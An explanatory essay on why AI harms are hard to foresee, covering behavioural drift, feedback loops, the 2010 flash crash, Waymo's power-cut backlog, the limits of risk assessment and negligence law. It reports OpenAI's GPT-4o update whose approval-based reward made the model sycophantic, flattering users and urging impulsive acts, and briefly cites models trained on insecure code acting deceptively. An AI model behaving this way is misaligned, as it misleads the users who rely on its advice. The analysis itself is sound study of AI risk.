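An agent's behaviour can drift as its interactions accumulate, even if nobody updates it. Reed and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift", a phrase they borrow from Luca Nannini and co-authors. For example, the scheduling agent might keep notes on how its past changes went. After a few months, the notes record that the orthopaedic ward never objects to a delay, so the agent delays that ward more and more, even though its software has not changed since the day of the test.

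Drift is most dangerous when staff trust the system because of how it used to perform. Suppose that the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, that its serious errors rise from one a day to three, and that the theatre manager checks ten random decisions a day. In a month of 300 checks, she would find an average of 0.3 errors before the rise and 0.9 after it. She may well find none in either month and conclude that the system still deserves her trust.

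Hospitals' experience with sepsis tools suggests that misplaced reliance often begins when the tool is bought. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them on their own patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the Epic model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Staff can also rely on a tool too little. With the second version, a hospital would need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins in the next 12 hours. Nurses who learn that almost every alert is false may reasonably start to ignore them, and then miss a correct one. Staff rely on the tool too much if they are reassured by the absence of an alert during the first hour, when the model may not have a reliable score.

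### Predictions that change what they predict

Some systems cause drift themselves. In performative prediction, a prediction guides decisions and thereby changes the outcome it was about. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that estimate house prices. The estimates influence what people pay, and those prices then influence the next estimates. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the conditions or data that its later decisions depend on.

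The hospital's outpatient clinic offers an invented case that is simple enough to calculate. A model predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and the clinic double-books those patients, which means that it gives the same slot to somebody else as well. When both turn up, one of them waits for an hour, and some patients who have had that experience don't come next time. If the model predicts that a share p of appointments will go to waste, the share that patients actually miss in the next period is:

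p(next) = 0.15 + 0.5p

The 0.15 represents the absences that would happen whatever the clinic did, and the 0.5p represents the effect of double-booking, which grows with the prediction.

The rate starts at 20%, because receptionists already double-booked a few patients by hand. The model learns this figure from the records, the clinic double-books accordingly, and the next rate is 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 25%. When the clinic retrains the model on the new records, it predicts 25%, and the rate rises to 27.5%. After another round it is 28.75%. The rate keeps climbing towards 30%, where the prediction matches the outcome, since 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30.

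Without double-booking, the no-show rate would be 15%, half the level it is approaching. A manager can't discover this by checking the model against the records, because every period in them includes some double-booking. The check will instead be reassuring. The model's first three predictions were too low by 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points, so it seems to be getting steadily more accurate, and the conclusion that many patients fail to come also seems well founded. To find the rate without double-booking, the clinic would have to book a random group of patients normally and count how many came.

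How far the rate rises depends on the size of the feedback effect. At 0.5, each rise is half as large as the one before, so the rate settles. At 1.2, each rise would be larger than the last, and the rate would pass 60% after two rounds. A clinic that introduces such a model has no obvious way to know the size of the effect beforehand.

A similar loop could affect the sepsis figures. Doctors who receive an alert may order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The researchers accept that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced. The model also replaced an existing source of alerts, so it was less likely to change what doctors did. Alerts could also make the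 model look less accurate, because an alert that leads to treatment that prevents sepsis will appear in the records as a false alarm.

Text produced by language models ends up on the internet and in the training data of later models, which creates a feedback loop. Kolt and colleagues warn that errors and biases could compound from one generation of models to the next, and cite research in which training on AI-generated data made models worse. But they also note that such data was central to the development of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. The loop seems to do harm only under some conditions, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given model met them.

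### The crash of 6 May 2010

Machines can also produce surprises by reacting to one another, even if none of them learns. The trading programs behind the crash in US share prices on 6 May 2010 mostly followed fixed rules, and few people would now call them AI. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the US securities and futures regulators (the SEC and CFTC), share indices were already down by more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

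At 2:32 p.m. an institutional investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against further losses. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms seldom hold anything for long, and they soon began selling too. The combined selling drove the futures down by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

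By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were largely trading with each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The investor's program used volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but passing the same contracts back and forth raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. Total trading in those 14 seconds was roughly 55,000 contracts, and the program's 9% share of that would be about 5,000. Its rule therefore called for faster selling just when real buyers were disappearing.

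The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and the futures began to recover. The disruption lasted longer in individual shares because many firms' systems had paused or withdrawn when prices moved sharply. With hardly any serious offers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, replied that its markets had worked properly all day, that its controls had worked as designed and that the large order was a genuine hedge. These claims are compatible with the regulators' account, because the harm came from the combination of the investor's rule and the high-frequency traders' habit of selling quickly in a nervous market. The rule works well as long as high volume means many willing buyers, and the habit does little damage as long as others will buy.

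The regulators' careful investigation had identified the imbalance between sellers and buyers that helped to cause the crash, but it had missed one reason for that imbalance. The CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* (2016) describes an order against a trader named Sarao, who had placed large sell orders that he did not intend to carry out, a practice known as spoofing. The order found that he had contributed to the imbalance. People who predict how several automated systems will interact have less information than those investigators had, because they have no record of the day. They could still have worked out on paper what a seller that follows volume would do if volume stopped being a guide to demand.

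### Waymo cars in San Francisco's power cut

A more recent case involves Alphabet's Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and turned off traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars that stopped mid-ride, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

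Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where cars take turns, and the fleet passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car occasionally requests confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited for a response, adding to the congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over.

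A queue of this kind can fail suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people each answer one request a minute. If nine requests arrive each minute, the team keeps up and cars wait about a minute. If 15 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after 20 minutes there are 100 unanswered requests. A car that sends a request at that point will wait ten minutes. Requests are arriving only two-thirds faster, but the wait is ten times as long and still growing. Tests with small power cuts don't reveal this problem, because the team still has spare capacity during them.

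Waymo is an interested party, and its account omits the number of requests, the length of the delays and the number of cars that stalled. Its explanation is still plausible, partly because it faults the company's own precaution, which had not been adapted to a larger fleet. Power cuts are a known risk in California, so Waymo could have estimated beforehand how many requests a citywide one would generate, though not when it would happen or which streets its cars would block. The company has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can drive more decisively, which should mean fewer requests but also fewer checks.

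### One model in many places

All Waymo's cars ran the same software, so they all became cautious at the same time. The same can happen across separate organisations that depend on one model. Kolt and colleagues point out that firms adapt a few large models to many uses, which is efficient but lets a minor defect in one model reach every product built on it. Failures that look separate may then be correlated, so that when one occurs, others are more likely.

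Suppose three hospitals in a city each have a 1% chance of a serious scheduling breakdown on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all three happen on the same day is 0.01^3, or one in a million. If all three hospitals use the same agent and every breakdown comes from a fault in its model, the chance is 1%, or three or four days a year. A hospital in trouble could then never send its urgent patients to a neighbour, which it could nearly always do if the breakdowns were independent. Managers who study only their own hospital's logs cannot foresee this, because those logs look the same in both cases.

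Real cases fall between these extremes. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, but the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied had each adjusted it to their own patients and got rather different results. Local adjustment probably makes failures less alike, but buying from different suppliers may not make failures independent. Kolt and colleagues note that the same type of attack can work against different models with similar designs.

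Failures can also be correlated within one model. Kolt and colleagues cite research showing that models that produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. An organisation that finds one fault in its agent should therefore be less confident about the agent's other tasks, even those that seem unrelated. An advantage of using a common model is that a single correction can repair every copy, as Waymo hopes to do with its update.

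### What "emergent" explains

Kolt and colleagues bring feedback, interaction and correlated failure together by treating AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems. They quote the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1962 described a complex system as having many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that inferring the properties of the whole from those of the parts is "not a trivial matter". Complex systems can show emergence, in which the whole displays patterns that no central controller designed. They are also prone to cascades, in which damage spreads from one network to another. For instance, a power cut may bring down part of the internet, and the loss of the internet may cause further power cuts.

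Kolt and colleagues expect an AI system linked to many other systems to pose more severe risks than one that works in a closed environment. For the hospital, this means that the scheduling agent's decisions become harder to foresee if it also exchanges messages with the ambulance service, the blood bank and the agents of other hospitals. They support the claim mainly with analogies from power grids, epidemics and financial markets rather than with measurements of AI systems, but the 2010 crash and the Waymo backlog both fit it.

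"Emergent" is less useful on its own. Simon defines it by how hard something is to infer, which depends on who is trying and how much effort they make. Calling an outcome emergent may therefore mean only that the speaker did not foresee it. An explanation should specify when the effect will occur and what change would prevent it. The missed appointments and the Waymo backlog can both fairly be called emergent, but their mechanisms explain them. The formula for missed appointments gives both the final rate and the effect of ending double-booking. The Waymo backlog grows when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

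The sudden abilities of language models mostly fail this test. Kolt and colleagues compare them to water freezing at a certain temperature. Physicists can give that temperature in advance and calculate how it changes with pressure. For most language model abilities, nobody can give the corresponding threshold until a model has crossed it. The comparison is a reasonable guess about what a future theory might look like, but for now "emergent" mainly means that no such theory exists.

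Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, complains that writers on AI policy often use "complexity" as a rhetorical label for anything difficult or uncertain. He separates complicated systems, which experts can take apart and predict, from complex ones, whose behaviour nobody can infer by analysing the parts alone. He argues this without data and treats the two as different in kind. The crash of 2010 suggests that the difference depends partly on how much effort goes into the analysis. An engineer who studied the investor's selling program by itself would have found nothing wrong, but one who studied it together with the high-frequency traders' habits could have seen the danger.

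Paz recommends simulations to reveal unintended consequences rather than to make exact predictions. A type of failure was foreseeable if an affordable simulation would have revealed it, however complex the system. The hospital could run last year's waiting lists through its agent, add simple assumptions about how wards and surgeons respond to delays, and let a tenth of the urgency codes go out of date. It would probably learn a good deal about which patients lose their places. But the simulation would include only the reactions its builders had thought of, so it might miss surgeons inflating their codes to beat the agent.

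## Why conventional risk assessment struggles

Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants prepare for failure with risk assessments, which list possible harms and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. AI companies and regulators have adopted the method. A risk assessment covers only the failures somebody thought to include, and critics argue that this and other weaknesses make it unsuitable for AI. Nuclear engineers faced similar criticism more than 40 years ago, and some of their answers still apply.

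### The conventional procedure

In a conventional risk assessment, assessors list what could go wrong, estimate the likelihood and severity of each scenario, add safeguards, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital with a scheduling agent might list the risk that an out-of-date urgency code delays an urgent patient. It would use its records to estimate how often codes go out of date and how a day's delay affects urgent patients. It might then have nurses recheck the codes every morning, and decide whether it can accept the delays caused by out-of-date codes that the nurses miss.

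Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, put this procedure into mathematical form. They define risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario s has a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Organisations often reduce the set to a single number, the expected loss, by multiplying each probability by its consequence and adding up the results:

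expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

When probabilities are per year and consequences are in euros, their product is in euros per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. Kaplan and Garrick consider this single number misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital faces a 50% chance each year of a scheduling error that costs €20,000, and a 0.1% chance of a disaster that costs €10 million. Each adds €10,000 a year to the expected loss, but only the disaster could close a department. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that shows, for every amount of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. For the hospital, the curve would show a chance of about 50% at €20,000 and 0.1% at €10 million.

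In Kaplan and Garrick's view, safeguards can make a risk as small as people like, but never zero. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Fry, following Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, notes that regulators who use risk assessment must also define who or what is at risk. These are choices about whose interests count. For example, somebody must decide whether a two-week delay to a knee operation is a harm.

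### Five assumptions

Anyone who relies on this procedure for AI decisions makes five assumptions:

- The list of scenarios is nearly complete.
- Past data or tests supply the probabilities.
- The system stays as it was during the assessment.
- People can trace harm to a component.
- The assessor has both the knowledge and the control to act on the results.

AI decisions strain all five, but there is something to be said in defence of each.

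An agent that chooses its own steps can fail in more ways than anyone could list. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine needed over a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make drug harms countable. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power, worried that its list of scenarios also left out those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but replied that the list for every alternative to a reactor is incomplete too, so incompleteness alone cannot settle which to choose. They also proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Their reply is strongest when the alternatives are equally familiar. A hospital that has scheduled operations by hand for decades probably faces less risk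 from "other" failures if it continues than if it switches to an agent.

Data on AI failures are scarce because the systems are new and their makers replace them often. Results from one site may also not hold at another, as hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model. Assessors can still use probabilities when data are scarce. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which people measure in repeated trials, from probability, which expresses how confident someone is, and they argue that people without data can only use probability in this sense. An assessor can therefore assign 0.1% to an event that has never happened. The number makes her opinion easier to compare and challenge, but it may still be badly wrong, and another honest expert might choose a figure a hundred times higher. The shortage of data is less of a problem for common errors, because a heavily used agent soon produces plenty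 of data on them.

Drift and feedback can change an AI system after people have assessed it. Engineers have long dealt with changing systems by repeating the assessment, and Fry notes that the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial change. This is difficult partly because of the time it takes. If each review takes 100 hours of a hospital clinician's time and the software firm updates the agent every month, the reviews take 1,200 hours a year, or most of a full-time job. Drift without an update is even harder to handle because the hospital has no signal that it should reassess the system.

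The assumption about components comes from conventional engineering. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) gives the example of a power network, which engineers can divide into generators, transformers and lines. The engineers then combine the failure rates of these parts. A neural network, the type of model behind most modern AI, has no separate parts that engineers could treat this way. An assessor can instead treat the whole agent as one component and study the checks around it. Suppose the agent makes one serious error a day, the ward misses 20% of these errors, and the theatre manager misses half of those that get past the ward. The hospital should then expect 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 harmful delays a day, or one every ten days. But if the same out-of-date code misleads the agent, the ward and the manager, both checks will nearly always fail together,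 and the hospital should expect close to one harmful delay a day.

Finally, the person who assesses an AI system often lacks either the necessary knowledge or the power to change anything. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Similarly, a software firm may know about a danger in its AI system that the hospital using it does not. Airlines do not design their aircraft either, but aviation regulators make manufacturers pass on what they learn. The fault may therefore lie more in the AI industry's habits than in risk assessment. However, better communication would not be enough when the danger comes from a combination that neither organisation has tested.

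### What a clean test shows

Tests can supply some of the missing probabilities, but a test without failures proves less than it seems to. Suppose the hospital runs n independent tests of its agent and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p for which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

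Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher than this, the hospital would have had a chance of more than 95% of seeing at least one error. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which might be far lower. It is roughly the worst rate that the clean result leaves open. The following table applies it to the agent's 1,000 daily decisions, again with two minutes of a clinician's time for each check:

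| Clean tests | Upper bound on error rate | Serious errors this still allows | Time to check the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days | 1,000 hours |
| 1,095,000 | 0.00027% | 1 a year | 36,500 hours |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the hospital still cannot rule out one serious error a day. Ruling out more than one a year would take a clinician about 20 years of full-time work.

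Even these bounds hold only if the tests are independent, and tests are not independent when errors come in batches. The faulty data feed, for example, causes 20 errors on one day in 20. If the hospital takes its 3,000 test decisions from three days of records, there is an 86% chance (0.95³) that none of the three was a bad day. The test would then find no errors, even though the agent averages one serious error a day. The hospital would need records from 59 days for a 95% chance of including a bad one.

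The mixture of cases matters as much. If ten of every 1,000 decisions concern emergencies, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Finding no errors in those 30 gives an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate for emergencies, which still allows one error a day among the patients with the most to lose. The hospital could instead take all 3,000 test decisions from past emergencies, which take about 300 days to accumulate. With the same 100 hours of checking, finding no errors would bound the error rate for emergencies at 0.1%, or one error every 100 days. The hospital would learn nothing about errors in knee operations, but the better evidence on emergencies is probably worth that loss.

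The formula also gives a rough size for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Suppose the hospital scheduled by hand for 20 years, or 7,300 days, without meeting a serious type of failure that was missing from its list. The upper bound on the chance of meeting one is then about 0.04% a day. After 30 such days with the agent, the bound is about 10% a day. Kaplan and Garrick recommend Bayes' theorem, a more flexible rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

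These calculations are valid only if the tests resemble real use and measure the right thing. If they do not, running more of the same tests does not help.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after the new version did well in most of its tests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Its replies flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

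A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users, but also questions about topics such as suicide and health. In-house experts talked to the model to see whether its behaviour felt right. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use.

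The automated tests generally looked good, and users liked the new version. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than a few experts' unease.

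OpenAI's early explanation is that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Engineers who tested each change separately could easily have missed this. The A/B test had a related flaw, because it relied partly on users' approval, which training had just begun to reward more strongly. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without fixing this flaw. A hospital would make the same mistake if it trained its agent to please surgeons and then relied on those surgeons to judge whether the agent was safe.

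OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' impressions, and let some volunteers try new versions early. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is hard to quantify and the A/B tests look good.

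Sycophancy was an easy risk to anticipate, since OpenAI's own guidelines for the model already discouraged it. A defender of risk assessment could fairly say that OpenAI had not completed the procedure, because it identified the risk but did not measure it before release. But the risk had also grown. OpenAI writes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. An assessment from 2024 could have been accurate at the time and still have given sycophancy too little weight for 2025.

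### How AI companies look for unknown risks

A new test for sycophancy will not find the next problem missing from the list. To find it, a company has to search without a fixed target, for example through open-ended red teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour of kinds nobody has specified. Few companies promise to do so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the policies in which 12 AI companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (first published in December 2025 and since revised) uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the policy does not mention a practice, and 100% means that it meets the highest possible standard.

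| Company | Overall | Finding unknown risks before release | Monitoring for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
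| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

Nine of the 12 companies score zero on finding unknown risks before release. The other three earn their points for brief remarks: Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks". On most criteria, weak companies could improve by copying stronger ones. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched its best-performing peer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Copying would help little with finding unknown risks before release, because the highest score on that criterion is 10%.

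The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because its policy does not mention the practice. The study used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which is another reason for caution. Even so, differences in drafting cannot easily explain a gap this wide across 12 companies.

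The study also suggests that many companies have not carried out the conventional procedure in full, at least judging by what they publish. All 12 score below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and none publishes probability and severity scores for its scenarios. Their surprises are therefore weak evidence against risk assessment, because skipped steps may explain some of them.

### Paz's objection

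Paz thinks completing the steps would not be enough. He accepts that risk-based approaches are useful in limited contexts, but calls them "structurally incapable" of managing harm that emerges from complex systems. In his view, risk comes from interactions that keep changing, but these approaches treat it as a property of a system, so finer categories, better measures and more data will not help.

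In his main example, an imaginary regulator tries to prevent discrimination by classifying AI systems for hiring and credit as high-risk and requiring bias audits, documentation and human oversight. Firms respond by splitting each system into smaller parts, such as a filter, a recommender and a human review, none of which counts as high-risk by itself. Audits of the individual parts find nothing wrong, but the combination still discriminates. Smaller firms that cannot afford the paperwork leave the market, yet the regulation looks successful by every formal measure.

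Firms respond to rules in this way often enough to make the story plausible, but Paz offers no data on how common it is. The story also shows less than he claims, because an auditor who compared the final hiring decisions for different groups of applicants would find the discrimination without knowing which part had caused it. The regulator's mistake was to assess the parts separately, and it could correct that without abandoning risk assessment. Paz's own proposals would also require risk assessment. He wants regulators to map interactions and run simulations, and someone would then have to decide which simulated harms are likely and serious enough to act on. He concedes at one point that his approach keeps risk assessment but sets it within a broader understanding of the system.

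### Four repairs

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for spacecraft and nuclear reactors. In a reactor, they trace the sequences of events that could damage the core and estimate the probability of each. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method to AI by replacing a diagram of components with a systematic survey of the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access through its tools. Assessors trace paths from each of these to possible harms. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as a likelihood between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and record their evidence and assumptions.

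This helps with three of the assumptions. The survey makes the list of scenarios depend less on what comes to mind, the bands avoid false precision where data are scarce, and the paths do not require separate components. Written assumptions may be the most useful part. If the hospital's assessment includes the statement "urgency codes are never more than a day old", any nurse who reads it can object. Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the method into a workbook, and they cite its record in other industries. That record is only indirect evidence for AI, since they compare modern AI to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A direct test would compare assessors' bands with the failures that later occurred.

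System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues, starts with how a system is controlled instead of with failure rates. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes its underlying principle that safety arises from the interactions among a system's components, and that accidents happen when people or machines fail to enforce the necessary constraints. An analyst first names the losses to avoid, such as a patient dying while waiting for surgery. She then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. For every action, she asks when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late.

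In the hospital, postponing a patient is dangerous if his condition has worsened since a clerk entered his code. The diagram would show that the agent receives the code but no news from the ward, and that nobody is responsible for updating codes on a Sunday. The analyst could find this danger without probabilities, even though the agent, the clerk and the nurses all do what the hospital expects of them. STPA therefore mainly corrects the assumption that harm comes from a component, and it exposes cases in which someone has knowledge but no control. It works less well if an agent finds new tools or recruits other systems, because the diagram is then out of date. People also have to agree on which losses count. Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics cannot settle this and that those affected should have a say, but they support this with conceptual argument rather than trials of the method.

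Carpenter and colleagues focus on incomplete lists of risks, warning of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. Suppose there are ten kinds of disaster, each with a 2% chance of happening in any year. Over ten years, each has an 18% chance of happening at least once, so an organisation will typically have seen about two of them, and a list based on its own history will omit the other eight.

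One proposed remedy combines scenario writing with insurance underwriting, which estimates probabilities and losses so that an insurer can set a price. In a precedent from American terrorism insurance, a government programme asked insurers in 2024 to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction. For AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios, a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and costs, and decision-makers would combine the results, with the exercise repeated regularly. The underwriters need to be independent, presumably because people who have just written a vivid disaster scenario may overestimate its probability. They can also calm exaggerated fears by giving a low probability to a scenario that requires many unlikely steps.

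This proposal rests on a mathematical model. Under certain assumptions about the cost of producing scenarios, the combined process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than observed history alone. A field trial would be needed to test whether underwriters can price AI disasters that nobody has seen. The terrorism exercise shows that insurers can be made to produce such figures, but not that the figures are accurate.

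Organisations can also lengthen their lists of risks by learning from other people's failures. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a tool that takes a description of a new AI product and recommends relevant cases from 2,034 past incidents. It compares the text as well as features such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it recommended a case in which users of a chatbot service could see one another's private conversations, whereas a search for similar wording returned a dispute about training data for an image generator.

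GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the tool's recommendation over that of the simpler text search in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%), and in 128 of 150 (85%) for products from a later period. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the tool, though a human rater agreed with it in 86% of a sample of 50. In a separate study, 21 participants rated their risk plans more highly after using the tool, but the study had no control group, so they might have improved their plans just by spending more time on them. Tang and colleagues therefore have reasonable evidence that the tool finds relevant incidents, but they did not test whether it helps people foresee harms that later occur.

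The tool's monthly updates also help correct the assumption that nothing changes after the assessment. The collection contained only 346 incidents up to October 2024, so a list compiled then would have lacked most of the cases now available. Incidents still tend to lag behind products, because a new type of product has to fail before anyone can learn from its failures. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the products in the older part of the collection and 18% in the newer part.

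The hospital could try all four methods, and even the cheapest would probably reveal the problem with out-of-date codes. But none would give the hospital's assessors the information the software firm withholds, or the power to change a model the hospital does not own.

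## How the law treats harm that nobody foresaw

Suppose the cardiac patient dies after the hospital's scheduling agent postpones his operation. His family could sue the hospital, the software firm that sold it the agent, or the AI company that built the model. All three can truthfully say they did not foresee the agent's decision. This defence works best against a claim of negligence, which alleges that someone caused an injury by failing to take reasonable care. It is weaker against a claim over a defective product. A compensation fund could pay the family even if nobody had foreseen the death.

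### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Most of the debate about AI and foreseeability concerns American law. To win a negligence case there, as Abungu explains, the family must prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the two were closely enough connected, which lawyers call proximate cause. Foreseeability matters at three of these stages:

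| Stage | Who usually decides | What they ask | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Was harm to people like the claimant foreseeable? | Do scheduling errors endanger patients who are waiting for surgery? |
| Breach | Jury | How likely and how severe was the foreseeable harm, and what precautions were available? | Should staff have rechecked the urgency codes every morning? |
| Proximate cause | Jury | Was the injury of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk? | Is death during a delay the kind of harm that an out-of-date code threatens? |

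Courts disagree most about the role of foreseeability in deciding whether a duty of care exists. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a bystander some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen harm to her. A dissenting judge argued that everyone owes a general duty of care and that foreseeability should be considered under proximate cause. State courts still differ. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, while New York courts examine the circumstances of each case. The difference matters because a judge who finds no duty ends the case before a jury hears it.

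At the breach stage, the family doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because they took the same risk.

American courts often weigh that risk with the Hand formula, named after a judge. As Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, explain, a defendant is negligent if the probability of a loss (P) times its size (L) exceeds the burden of preventing it (B):

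P × L > B

Suppose, with invented figures, that out-of-date codes injure one patient every 100 days, at an average cost of €20,000. The expected harm is 0.01 × €20,000, or €200 a day. If a nurse could prevent nearly all of it by spending €50 worth of time on the codes each morning, a hospital that omits this work is negligent under the formula. Having a clinician review all 1,000 daily decisions would cost about €2,000 a day at €60 an hour, so the hospital would be negligent for omitting a full review only if the review would prevent more than €2,000 of harm a day.

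At the last stage, a claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. But courts have held that harm was foreseeable even when the chain of events was very odd, as in two cases that Abungu cites. In one, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi.

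### How broadly to describe the death

The family will describe the death as a patient harmed by a scheduling error, which anyone could foresee. The software firm will describe it as narrowly as it can. Abungu imagines a developer arguing that the error came from an emergent interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. In a state that examines duty case by case, that argument could persuade a judge to dismiss the claim. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu cites, say it is unclear how courts will decide whether injuries in an AI case were unforeseeable.

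How specifically to describe the harm depends on whether the question is duty or breach. A broad description makes sense for duty, where the judge only has to decide whether the firm owes patients any duty of care. For breach, a specific description such as "out-of-date codes push urgent patients down the list" is better because it points to a precaution that the jury can assess.

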